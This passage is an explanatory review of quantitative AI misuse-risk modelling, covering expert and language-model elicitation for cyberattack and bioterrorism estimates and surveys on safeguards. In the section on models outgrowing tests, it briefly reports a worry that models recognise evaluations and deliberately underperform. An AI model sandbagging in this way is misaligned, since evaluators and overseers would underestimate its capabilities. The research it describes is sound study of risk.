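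The main disagreement was about what solving a puzzle shows, and better wording would not have removed it. Murray and colleagues say that more puzzles of this kind won't settle it, and recommend tests that more closely resemble real attacks.

### Nine models of cyberattacks

The pilot covered one step of one attack. In December 2025 the same organisation published *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which models nine whole attacks, from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by states. It calculates the expected damage per year from four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attempt. Murray, Quarks and colleagues first estimate each factor for a world without useful AI, using police, industry and media reports. Experts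 then estimate how each factor changes as AI models solve harder test tasks.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) explain in a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, how they chose the indicators. They wanted tests that other researchers trusted, that resembled the steps of an attack, and on which the best models still scored well below the maximum. They also wanted tasks that could be ranked by difficulty. From about two dozen candidates, they chose Cybench and BountyBench, which consists of 40 real software flaws that companies had paid outsiders to find.

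Uplift studies give more direct evidence than benchmarks by comparing how people perform a task with and without AI help. However, they are expensive, and each covers only the models that exist at the time. An organisation can run a benchmark cheaply on every new model, and experts can estimate what a score would mean before any model reaches it. But benchmarks match the harms poorly. For instance, the researchers had no suitable benchmark for tricking people, so they had to infer how useful a model would be for that from its performance on hacking tasks.

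For the human panel, Murray, Quarks and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. The panel worked on one of the nine models, which covered ransomware attacks on small companies. Each expert estimated the model's ten factors at five difficulty levels each, making 50 estimates. Each estimate consisted of the four answers IDEA requires, with reasons. The experts answered on their own time, met online for a discussion led by superforecasters (generalists who have ranked among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments), and then revised their answers individually.

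This fixed several faults in the pilot. The experts had weeks instead of minutes, and did some simple calibration exercises. "Can solve" was also defined more clearly, to mean that the model succeeds on the task more than nine times out of ten and mostly fails on anything harder. But the procedure took so much expert time that language models simulating experts supplied the estimates for the other eight attacks.

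The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the test tasks got harder. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that baseline. Another gave the same answer for all five difficulty levels of a factor. Either answer might have been deliberate, but a consistency check would flag both so that the analyst could ask the experts about them.

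### Distance from the group is not error

Murray, Quarks and colleagues also examined whether experts were less sure when they disagreed with the others. For each expert, they calculated the correlation between the width of the expert's ranges and how far the expert's best guesses were from the group's average. A correlation near 1 means the expert gave the widest ranges where their best guesses were furthest from the average. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.80, with an average of 0.38.

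This correlation measures whether more confident experts are closer to the group's answer, rather than to the true one, so it does not measure calibration. Suppose eight experts estimate about 50 attackers and a ninth estimates 190, all with narrow ranges. If the true number is 200, the ninth expert was right to be confident, but their answer lowers the correlation. The other eight raise it by being confident in a wrong number. The researchers acknowledge that the whole group could be far from the truth.

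The measure also uses the width of a range without accounting for how sure the expert was of it. Questions about large quantities tend to produce both wide ranges and large disagreements, which can raise the correlation for people who have no insight into their own uncertainty.

In the companion paper, Murray, Barrett and colleagues ran a different kind of test. They sent a cybersecurity expert twelve baseline probabilities to review, after replacing three of them with false ones and inventing reasons to match. The reviewer objected to all three, which shows they were paying attention. But this was only one person, and the test provides little evidence about the other nine estimates, because someone who sees a plausible number first may accept it without working out their own.

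In seven of the nine models, the AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage, and AI that saturated both benchmarks raised it further. In the other two, the AI of late 2025 lowered the expected damage, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which removed extreme losses from the average. Murray, Quarks and colleagues recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions.

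### How errors multiply along a chain

An attack succeeds only if every necessary step does, so the models multiply the probabilities of the steps. If an attack has five steps, and an attacker who reaches a step has a 60% chance of completing it, the whole attack has about an 8% chance of success.

> 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.078, or about 8%

If a panel says 70% for each step instead, the result is 17%, and if it says 50%, the result is 3%. An error of 10 points at every step therefore more than doubles or halves the result. An AI model that raised the true probability of each step from 60% to 70% would have the same effect as the first error, so an unnoticed bias can be as large as the uplift the panel is trying to measure.

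If the 10-point errors go in random directions, they partly cancel, and the result is typically off by a factor of about 1.5. But a panel that misjudges what a test result means will probably err in the same direction at every step. If its estimates are 10 points too high at every step, and it also overestimates the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack by a factor of two each, its estimate of the yearly damage will be about 17 times too high.

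Each probability also has to be conditional on success at the earlier steps, and experts can easily forget this. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and have a 90% chance at each step, while the other half are unskilled and have a 10% chance. Averaged over all attackers, each step has a 50% success rate, and multiplying five of those rates gives about 3%. But the attackers who complete the first step are mostly the skilled ones, so the success rate at the second step is 82%. The true chance of completing all five steps is about 30%, nearly ten times as high.

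*Scalable Delphi* (2026) reran the ransomware elicitation with language models as the panel and traced a systematic gap in the estimates to this kind of ambiguity about what the target quantity was conditional on.

The risk models also treat some factors as unrelated when they probably aren't. For example, an attack that succeeds more often is more profitable, and should attract more attackers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the report of the 2026 workshop, says that most current models assume independence and that this is rarely justified, since an AI model that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at others. Estimating the connections would take a lot of extra work, because five factors have 10 pairs that might be related and ten factors have 45.

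An analyst could avoid the multiplication by asking experts directly for the yearly damage. Murray, Barrett and colleagues write that narrow questions are often easier to answer and show which step matters most to a defender. But they also note that a fixed chain of steps leaves out routes that an expert answering a broad question might have allowed for, and that experts answering narrow questions may each imagine a different attack.

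Asking a panel for both a direct estimate and an estimate of each step would take little extra effort. If the direct estimate and the product of the step estimates differ by a factor of ten, the experts can look for the reason before anyone uses either number.

### From a laboratory trial to a yearly risk

Experts have less to estimate when a test measures something closer to the harm itself. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, Righetti (2025) asks how much each of two possible test results should raise the estimated risk that one person, or a very small group, deliberately causes an epidemic. In the first, a randomised trial finds that AI help enables an additional 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. In the second, a panel of experts judges that AI helps people produce satisfactory plans for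 an attack.

The model has six factors: the number of people with various levels of training, the share who could make a virus, the share the authorities would stop, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attempt becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths. Righetti estimated them from past cases, comparable events in other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews. Six subject experts and five superforecasters then reviewed the analysis and gave their own estimates. The brackets show 90% ranges, and the figures assume no new safeguards.

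| | Before AI crosses the thresholds | After | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% a year (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% a year (0.15–13%) | From 2,000 to 14,000 |
| Reviewers' medians | 0.1% a year (0.01–1%) | 0.6% a year (0.1–3.3%) | From 2,000 to 8,000 |

The ranges are so wide that Righetti's upper value without AI help is higher than the central estimate with it. The relative increase is less uncertain than either level, because some of the factors are the same in both cases. If the chance that an attempt becomes an epidemic is half of what Righetti assumed, both yearly risks are too high, but the ratio between them hardly changes. Righetti's estimate rises about sevenfold and the reviewers' about sixfold.

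That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the reviewers saw Righetti's numbers in the analysis they were reviewing and may have anchored on them. A second panel that received only the evidence, without the numbers, would be a better check.

A conversion like this lets a decision-maker compare a test result with a limit on harm. Righetti values the 12,000 additional expected deaths at about $100 billion, the threshold for severe harm that Righetti takes from OpenAI's safety framework. The reviewers' medians imply 6,000 additional deaths, or about $50 billion at the same value per death. The two estimates are close by the standards of this field, but only Righetti's reaches $100 billion. Both could count as severe if the limit were stated in deaths instead of dollars.

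### When models outgrow the test

A mapping from test scores to risk estimates is useful only while models score in the middle of the scale. In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the Cybench tasks. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released early in 2025, solved about 20%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved between 55% and 60% later that year. The best result on BountyBench in the same study was 12.5%. Those scores are more than a year old, and if models kept improving at a similar pace, their Cybench scores have since reached the top of the scale.

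The mapping gives the same risk estimate to every model that solves all the test's tasks, even if some are more capable than others. One model might barely solve the hardest task, while a later one can also carry out a whole attack without help. At best, the panel's estimate for a full score is a minimum for every later model, and only if it was right for the first model to get that score.

A high score can also be weaker evidence of skill than the panel assumed, because the model may have seen the answers in training. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* reports a related worry from workshop participants, that models may recognise when someone is testing them. A model that holds back on purpose would appear safer than it is.

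The obvious remedy is to switch to a harder test, but each expert on the panel would then have to make another 50 estimates for each attack. Murray, Barrett and colleagues say that one risk model can take up to a month of part-time work. The workshop's participants welcomed more realistic tests, such as the simulated computer networks that the UK's AI Security Institute uses. These should stay useful for longer than puzzles, and experts should have to guess less about how test performance relates to a real attack.

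The baseline also goes out of date. As criminals adopt AI, there will be fewer recent attacks carried out without it to use for comparison. Murray, Quarks and colleagues based their baseline mainly on statistics from before criminals widely used AI, and other conditions have changed since then. Ransom payments, for instance, can vary greatly from one year to the next.

### Which conditions carry over

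Some arguments for structured elicitation apply in any field. Averaging experts' estimates reduces unrelated errors, and discussion can reveal misreadings. In the pilot, though, two people's misreadings were discovered only after the workshop.

The evidence that groups give accurate answers is harder to apply to AI risk, because it comes from questions whose answers soon became known. Experts on AI risk get little feedback, and what they get is hard to interpret. If damage from attacks rises after a new model comes out, the model may be the cause, but defences, criminals' methods and other AI models will also have changed.

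Suitable experts are also scarce. The pilot ended with five complete sets of usable answers and the ransomware study had nine people, both fewer than the 10 to 20 that Hemming and colleagues recommend. The workshop's participants thought that useful estimates require deep knowledge of the field and a good understanding of AI, and that few people have both. Murray, Barrett and colleagues expect the shortage to be worse in biology, which overlaps less with AI than cybersecurity does. Superforecasters are easier to find, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* leaves open whether they can judge how much an AI model would help with a specific technical step.

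Test questions would be the easiest of the missing conditions to supply. Neither SaferAI panel reported scores on any, so there is no basis for weighting one expert above another or choosing between Group A and Group B. Questions about future benchmark scores would not be enough, because the two groups disagreed about what a model's abilities mean for the people who use it.

Uplift studies come closer to that. Murray, Barrett and colleagues hope to register predictions of such studies' results in advance. A panel could see a model's benchmark scores and predict how much better novices will do with its help, before the researchers publish the answer. If a model that solves four-hour puzzles barely improved novices' results compared with working without one, that would favour Group B's reading, while a large improvement would favour Group A's. Each study would yield only a few answers, often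 related to one another, so it might take years to collect the 10 or 15 that weighting requires. Even then, an expert who predicts novices' results well might misjudge how well criminals would do, since criminals choose their own targets and can keep trying for months.

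## Judging safeguards and other management actions

After estimating how much an AI model adds to a risk, a panel may have to judge management actions, the steps people could take to lower that risk. Examples include adding a safeguard to the model and requiring suppliers of dangerous materials to check their customers. The benefit of an action is the difference between the future with it and the future without it. Only one of these futures will happen, so nobody can observe the difference.

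Conservation managers have the same problem. Suppose a reserve holds 100 rare birds, the managers start trapping foxes, and five years later 90 birds are left. If only 60 would have survived without the trapping, it saved 30 birds, even though it appears to have failed. An expert who predicted a benefit of 30 birds would have been exactly right, but counting the birds could not show that.

Comparing places with and without the action can also mislead, because people tend to act where the risk is already high. Suppose 100 hospitals are attractive targets, each with a 10% chance of a crippling cyberattack in a year, and 100 others each have a 1% chance. Offline backups halve the chance at any hospital. If 80 of the attractive targets have backups but only 20 of the others do, the 100 hospitals with backups can expect 4.1 crippling attacks a year and the 100 without can expect 2.8, which makes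 backups look harmful.

Comparisons over time have the opposite fault. Governments and companies often act just after an unusually bad year, and the next year would probably have been better anyway.

### Asking for the difference

The analyst has to ask about both futures and keep everything else in them the same. For the backup systems, the questions might read:

> In January 2027, Congress votes on whether to pay for offline backup systems in hospitals. The vote is close enough to go either way. If the bill passes, and 70% of US hospitals have working backups by 30 June 2027, how many hospitals will turn ambulances away because of cyberattacks in the following 12 months? If the bill fails, and hospitals buy backups only with their own money, how many will turn ambulances away because of cyberattacks in the same 12 months? How many fewer will do so if the bill passes than if it fails?

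The close vote stops the experts from taking the result as evidence about other conditions. If the question said only "if Congress pays for backups", some experts would reason that Congress would do this only after a wave of attacks, and they would give a higher number for the future with backups. A conditional probability reflects everything the condition suggests about the world, but the decision-maker wants to know only what the backups would change.

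Experts also need a description of the future without the bill. Some hospitals would buy backups anyway, so an expert who assumes that none would do so will overestimate the bill's effect.

The 70% specifies compliance, or how widely and how well people carry out the action. Experts can give very different answers if they have to guess the level of compliance. Suppose a safeguard stops 90% of attempts to misuse the AI models that have it, and 60% of all attempts involve those models. The safeguard then stops 54% of all attempts. If half of the people it stops switch to an unprotected model and succeed there, it prevents only 27%. Three experts who agree on all these facts could answer 90%, 54% and 27% when asked how much misuse the safeguard would prevent.

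The time window should start when the action takes effect, which is why the example skips the first half of 2027. The window also needs an end, because some safeguards weaken as people find ways around them.

### One ranking, two sizes

Dan expected cyberattacks to make 20 hospitals turn ambulances away next year, and Eve expected 60. Now they judge two actions, the backup systems and a rule that AI developers must check the identity of users who want help with hacking tasks. The brackets show their 90% ranges.

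| | Dan | Eve |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals affected with no new action | 20 (10–30) | 60 (40–80) |
| Hospitals affected with identity checks | 18 (9–28) | 48 (30–68) |
| Hospitals affected with backups | 16 (8–25) | 30 (16–46) |
| **Reduction from identity checks** | 2 (0–4) | 12 (5–20) |
| **Reduction from backups** | 4 (1–7) | 30 (18–42) |

Both experts think backups would do more good. If the two actions cost the same and the government can afford only one, it should choose backups, and it doesn't need to find out which expert is right.

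It does need to know the size of the benefit to decide whether to buy backups at all. Suppose they cost $15 million a year and sparing one hospital is worth $1 million. The benefit is then twice the cost by Eve's estimate and about a quarter of the cost by Dan's.

The analyst can't get the range for the reduction by subtracting the other ranges. Eve's range is 40 to 80 without backups and 16 to 46 with them, so subtraction would give a reduction of anywhere from 40 − 46 = −6 to 80 − 16 = 64. The negative value suggests that backups might do harm, which Eve doesn't believe. The analyst asks about the reduction separately because Eve is mainly unsure how many attacks there will be, and a year with many attacks would raise the number with or without backups.

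Dan and Eve's estimates of the benefit differ by a factor of 7.5 for two reasons. Eve starts from three times as many affected hospitals, and she thinks backups would spare half of them, while Dan thinks they would spare a fifth. If Dan accepted Eve's view of backups but kept his own starting number, his estimate would rise from 4 to 10. The panel can discuss the two disagreements separately. Figures from recent years would help the panel estimate the starting number, and a trial in a few dozen hospitals would help it estimate the effect of backups.

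### Biological risk with and without safeguards

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study in which 46 experts and 22 generalist superforecasters answered questions of this kind. Both groups estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Of the experts, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 11 in biosecurity only and 8 in laboratory biology only.

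The participants gave a baseline estimate and then considered 13 hypothetical results from tests of AI models. In one, a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The participants also considered two safeguards. The first was a requirement that developers keep the weights of their most advanced models private and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions. (Anyone with a model's weights, the numbers that define it, can run it without the developer's controls.) The second was laws in major economies requiring sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders.

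| Condition | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top virology team | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with both safeguards | 0.4% |

The superforecasters gave similar answers about the effect of AI capabilities, and they also expected safeguards to reduce the risk substantially. In the influenza scenario, the two safeguards together lowered the median expert's estimate by 0.85 percentage points, which is 68% of the total risk in this scenario, or 89% of the increase over the baseline.

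These percentages compare medians, which may come from different experts. Suppose three experts estimate a risk at 2%, 4% and 6%, and a safeguard would change their estimates to 1%, 4% and 2%. The median falls from 4% to 2%, a drop of two points. But the experts' reductions are 1, 0 and 4 points, so the median reduction is one point. An analyst who wants to report the typical expert's view of a safeguard should calculate each expert's reduction first, then take the median.

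The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% also may not come from virology skill alone. A model that can match the best virologists is probably good at many other tasks too, and some experts will have allowed for this in their estimates. A safeguard that removed only virology knowledge might then leave much of the increase in place.

The event is so rare that not seeing an epidemic in 2028 will hardly help to check these estimates. The experts' forecasts of when AI would reach these capabilities were easier to check. Most participants expected models to pass the virology threshold after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top virologists by April 2025, within months of the survey. The question was about outperforming the top team, which is slightly harder than matching it, but this can't explain an error of more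 than five years. Models had probably also passed another threshold, on long written answers about biological threats.

A government that trusted the forecast would have wrongly thought it had five years to pass a screening law. However, people who were wrong about when a capability would arrive may still be right about how much a safeguard would help, because that judgement depends more on knowledge of biology and crime than of AI progress.

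The result should also have raised the baseline. Someone who says 0.3% overall, and 1.5% if models match the virologists by early 2026, can't give that condition more than a 20% chance, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. Once they learn that the condition holds, they should raise their estimate to about 1.5% unless they have learned something else that lowers the risk.

A later survey by the same institute found no sign of such a rise. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about a slightly broader kind of outbreak in 2028, as part of a study of predictions about a laboratory trial. Their median estimate was again 0.3%. The two panels had different members, so perhaps the second group was less worried to begin with. Or people may give a high number for a hypothetical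 result and then find the real one less alarming. Asking the first panel again would show which explanation is right.

The middle half of the 77 answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. Two people at the ends of that range could agree that a safeguard would remove two-thirds of the risk and still differ by a factor of 200 on how many lives it would save. A panel that disagrees this much about the baseline risk should report a safeguard's proportional effect as well as the reduction in percentage points.

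### Mitigation in general

A much larger panel judged what a general effort to reduce AI risks would achieve. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the MIT FutureTech survey, in which experts spread 100 points over five defined levels of harm. The survey was a three-round Delphi held between September and November 2025. It involved 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so 34 to 163 people judged each of the 24 risks.

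For each risk, the experts spread their 100 points twice, once for each of two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no further protections against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The top level of harm, "catastrophic", includes, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses within five years. The table shows the average probability the experts gave to this level.

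| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Fall in percentage points | Proportional fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 10 | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 9 | 43% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% | 7 | 39% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% | 10 | 58% |

Under business as usual, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. With pragmatic mitigations, they still gave five risks more than a 10% chance, and all 24 at least a 5% chance.

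The largest falls in percentage points were mostly for the risks that started highest. Saeri and colleagues point out that these risks also had the most room to fall, so a large drop doesn't show that experts thought the risk was easy to reduce. Proportional falls partly correct for this. The estimated catastrophic risks from competition and dangerous capabilities both fell by about 10 points, but experts thought mitigation would remove more than half of the risk from competition and less than half of the risk from dangerous capabilities.

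The average severity rating fell by similar amounts for every risk, between 0.36 and 0.53 on the five-point scale. This average is hard to interpret because a fall of 0.44 could mean that an expert moved 44 of the 100 points from "catastrophic" to "severe" or from "minor" to "negligible", and the first change would matter far more.

The fall was statistically significant for all 24 risks, but this shows only that experts consistently gave lower ratings in the second scenario. Lower ratings were to be expected, because the same people rated both scenarios and the description of the second made clear that somebody was trying to reduce the risks. The falls were similar across very different risks, which may mean that many experts applied a general discount for "some effort" without working out what particular measures would do.

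Saeri and colleagues kept the description of pragmatic mitigations short because they thought that more detail, such as specifying a share of national income, might anchor the answers. They acknowledge that experts may therefore have imagined different policies. One expert could have been thinking of voluntary tests by developers and another of an international treaty. The survey also didn't ask which measures would work. It is evidence that these experts think AI risks can be reduced but not eliminated, and it gives a government little help in choosing between safeguards.

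The experts specialised in AI risk, and some nominated themselves, so they may be more worried than other experts. This could inflate the probabilities in both scenarios. It affects the proportional falls less, as long as more worried experts don't also have unusual views about mitigation.

### Agreeing that a measure works

An older survey compared 27 specific measures, but it asked experts how far they agreed that each would work. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 76 experts for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* while the European Union was preparing a code of practice for AI developers. The experts considered four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

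The most popular measure was reporting safety incidents and sharing security information. Between 70% and 91% of the experts agreed that it would effectively reduce risk, depending on the kind of risk. The figures were 70% to 86% for pre-release risk assessments and 62% to 87% for independent pre-release audits. At least 91% of the experts thought each of the 27 measures was technically feasible.

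The share of experts who call a measure effective doesn't show how much it would reduce the risk. Suppose all 76 experts think one measure would cut a risk by 2%. If they count any reduction as effective, the measure gets 100% agreement. Half of the experts think a second measure would cut the risk by 80%, and the other half think it would do nothing. That measure gets 50% agreement, but its average estimated effect is a 40% cut. Ranking the measures by agreement would put the wrong one first if the aim is to reduce the risk as much as possible.

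Agreement ratings favour measures that are familiar and unlikely to do harm. Incident reporting may well deserve its top ranking, but it would also score well if it were merely sensible practice for any developer.

The experts also had to assume that the law required the measures, that developers carried them out well and that competent regulators oversaw them. Uuk and colleagues list this among the survey's limitations. Under these assumptions, a measure that works only with excellent enforcement gets the same rating as one that works even when developers do the minimum, so the ratings don't help a regulator with few staff choose between them.

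An organiser can use such a survey to shorten a long list before a panel estimates effects. Uuk and colleagues had done something similar with 15 people at a conference, who rated an earlier list of 37 measures. The panel can then answer the questions about two futures for the measures that remain.

### Predictions that someone later checked

AI safeguards have no comparable record of predicted and measured effects, but some other fields do. In conservation, the usual test of a prediction is what happens after managers act.

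*Comparing expert predictions and empirical data* (Bennett, Haslem and colleagues, 2023) tested eight ornithologists' predictions of which birds would be found at 20 sites in south-eastern Australia where farmland had been replanted with trees. According to the researchers' article in The Conversation, *We rely on expert predictions to guide conservation*, each ornithologist received a map of the sites, details such as their size and age, and a list of more than 100 species seen in the district. Other experts then surveyed the sites.

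The ornithologists as a group were better at judging which species were more likely to appear than how many would appear. The species they thought more likely on average generally appeared at more sites. But individual ornithologists considered anywhere from 15 to 45 species likely at a typical site, while the surveys found an average of 19.

Experts have had mixed success judging actions to protect threatened species. In New South Wales, experts predicted how six species would respond to management plans, and five years later the monitoring data closely matched the predictions for three of them. In another case, experts estimated the benefits of several actions for the malleefowl, a ground-nesting Australian bird. Their estimates conflicted with some of the field evidence about which actions work, according to the NESP Threatened Species Recovery Hub's *Lessons from using expert elicitation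 where scientific uncertainty is high*.

The tests in Victoria and New South Wales checked only the experts' predictions of what would happen with the action. The bird surveys couldn't show how many species would have lived on the farms without the new trees. A species that did as well as the experts predicted might have done so without the plan.

Randomised experiments come much closer to measuring the difference. Chance decides who gets a treatment, so the people who don't get it show roughly what would have happened without it to those who do. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) studied predictions of research results, including the effects of treatments. The predictions came from the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers collect forecasts for their own studies. The platform hosted 100 projects between 2020 and 2024, with 53,298 forecasts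 in total, and the paper had results for 66 of the projects.

On average, forecasters overestimated the effects of treatments, but their average forecasts correlated fairly well with the actual effects. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the study's field made no difference. People who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate.

An earlier experiment assessed forecasts of size and ranking separately. DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked 208 academic experts how hard people would work at a dull typing task under 15 treatments, which offered various payments and psychological encouragements. The experts' average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. The experts predicted the amount of effort better than non-experts did, but they were no better at ranking the treatments.

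Ranking can also fail completely. *Megastudies Improve the Impact of Applied Behavioural Science* (Milkman and colleagues, 2021) describes a "megastudy", a single large experiment that tests many ideas at once. Teams of scientists designed 54 programmes to make people exercise more, which were tested on 61,293 members of an American gym chain. About 45% of the programmes significantly increased weekly gym visits, by between 9% and 27%. Outside judges failed to predict which programmes would work best.

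In some settings, experts therefore seem to be better at ranking actions than at estimating the size of their effects, but this isn't a general rule. Ranking is easiest when the options differ greatly. A high payment and no payment have such different effects on effort that most people can put them in the right order. A team of scientists had considered all the gym programmes promising, and most had small, similar effects, so chance variation in the measurements could also change their order. A shortlist of AI safeguards is probably more like the gym programmes, because experts have already removed the options that seemed unlikely to work.

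Choosing the highest-rated action from a list adds another error. Suppose ten safeguards would each cut a risk by 20%, and a panel's estimates are typically off by 10 percentage points in random directions. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 35% on average, so the safeguard ranked first will usually cut the risk by less than the panel estimated, even though the panel isn't biased.

DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend giving more weight to people with a good record and shrinking forecasts, which means moving them closer to zero or to a typical effect. For example, if past forecasts in a field were on average twice as large as the real effects, an analyst could halve the new ones. Halving corrects the size of the forecasts but doesn't change their ranking. For AI safeguards, nobody knows the right factor, but the analyst can still check whether the decision would change if the benefit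 were half as large as the panel thinks. Halving Eve's estimate for the hospital backups would leave 15 hospitals spared, and sparing 15 is worth exactly what the backups cost.

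## Using language models as panel members

SaferAI's nine models of cyberattacks need thousands of estimates, far more than its human panel could supply. Tobias Lorenz and Mario Fritz note in *Scalable Delphi* that an ordinary three-round Delphi takes three to four months and that experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour. They repeated the ransomware elicitation with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in place of the experts, which took 11 minutes and cost $11.

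Speed matters because the evidence keeps changing. Reconvening nine cybersecurity experts every time a company releases a new AI model is impractical, but a simulated panel can answer again the same day. Judging whether its answers are good is much harder than getting them quickly.

### How a simulated panel works

The analyst starts with personas, short descriptions of experts for the language model to imitate. Lorenz and Fritz used five, including a malware specialist, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. SaferAI had a language model write its personas, including a "red team operator" who stages attacks on large companies to test their defences.

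Next, the analyst prepares an evidence pack with the question, the assumptions, the baseline without AI and a description of the test task. The language model receives this pack once for each persona. Each time, it gives an estimate, a range and written reasons, without access to the other answers.

Another copy of the language model acts as the mediator. It summarises the spread of the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower values, without attributing them to particular panelists. Each panelist then confirms or revises its estimate. The analyst averages the final estimates, or takes the median for quantities where one very large estimate would dominate the average.

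SaferAI's version, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, has only one round. Murray, Quarks and colleagues dropped the second round because it didn't significantly improve the estimates in early trials. They have the model work out which skills the test task requires before making an estimate. The model then has to check its first estimate for over- or underconfidence and consider what the estimate would imply in practice, as Murray, Barrett and colleagues describe.

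### Predicting benchmark scores

Lorenz and Fritz first tested their panels on scores that were already known. They took the published results of many AI systems on three hacking benchmarks, hid one score at a time, and asked the panel to estimate it from the others. The benchmarks were Cybench, BountyBench and CyberGym, which is a collection of 1,507 flaws in open-source software.

Estimates from panels running on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, two leading models of 2025, correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98. Their average errors were 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the remaining scores.

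The models probably weren't just remembering the answers. When Lorenz and Fritz asked them for the Cybench scores without showing them any other results, their errors were about three to four times as large.

The correlations for BountyBench overstate the panel's skill, though. The AI systems repaired 58% of the flaws on average but detected only 3%, so a panel could get a fairly high correlation just by noticing that repair is easier. Within each type of task, the average correlation was 0.71.

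The panels' skill disappeared when Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the AI systems and the benchmarks. The correlation fell to −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym. It can fall below zero because a panel with no other information guesses near the average of the visible scores, and hiding a high score lowers that average. Describing the benchmark hardly helped, while naming the AI systems restored most of the skill. The panels were therefore mainly using knowledge of which AI systems are stronger. That knowledge helps to estimate a missing benchmark score, but judging how much a strong system would help a criminal requires different knowledge.

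The panelists were much worse at expressing uncertainty. Their ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz attached no confidence level to these ranges and warned against reading them as credible intervals. An analyst who needs a 90% range therefore can't get one from such a panel without further work.

All of these predictions came from a single round, so they are evidence about the language models but don't show whether the mediator's feedback makes a panel more accurate.

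### The ransom question

One question in the ransomware study was about the average ransom across successful attacks. According to the experts' worksheet, 30% of victims pay, and the average payment is $550,000. The human experts started from $550,000. In both simulated panels, four of the five panelists multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, the average including victims who pay nothing. That is arguably the better answer if the question is read literally.

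Lorenz and Fritz then specified that they wanted the average among victims who pay, and every panelist's initial estimate was within 6% of $550,000. The GPT-5.1 panel's estimate stayed within 6% of the human median at every level of AI capability, while the Opus panel's estimate rose to 1.7 times the human median at the highest level.

Feedback had made the misunderstanding worse. One Opus panelist, the only panelist to use the intended reading, had started at $575,000. After the mediator reported that the panel's mean was $254,000 and that one estimate was notably higher, this panelist cut its estimate to $275,000, explaining that it was an outlier. The mediator had summarized the numbers, whereas in the reef study, discussion helped a person notice that they had misread the question.

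The Opus panelists never mentioned the multiplication in their written reasons. Lorenz and Fritz found it only in the reasoning traces, the longer text a model produces before its answer. Anyone who runs such a panel should therefore keep the traces as well as the reasons.

The episode suggests that even an inaccurate simulated panel could be useful for testing draft questions. An organiser could show it the questions before the human experts see them, and rewrite any that the simulated panelists interpret in different ways.

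A cheap panel of language models could also show whether asking directly for yearly damage gives a different total from multiplying estimates for each step of an attack. SaferAI wrote in the comments on its post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* that it would like to try both approaches but lacked the time and money to pay experts for them.

### Agreement with human experts

SaferAI compared its simulated experts with the nine human experts on the ransomware model. The simulated probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. The simulated estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound because the model multiplies its estimates together, so the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated one.

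The simulated experts also varied less than the humans. As AI capability rose, the humans gave more weight to extreme losses, while the simulated experts showed no clear pattern. An analyst mainly worried about rare disasters would lose important information by replacing the humans.

The simulated experts sometimes judged a more capable AI model to be less dangerous, even though SaferAI's instructions said that it could do everything the weaker one could. Murray, Quarks and colleagues suggest that the estimates may have depended on how relevant each test task seemed. The human experts saw all the tasks together, which may have led them to give steadily rising answers. Lorenz and Fritz let their panelists see their own earlier answers, and the panelists' ransom estimates rose at every level. Seeing earlier answers makes later ones more coherent, so coherence becomes a weaker test of the panelists'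 judgment.

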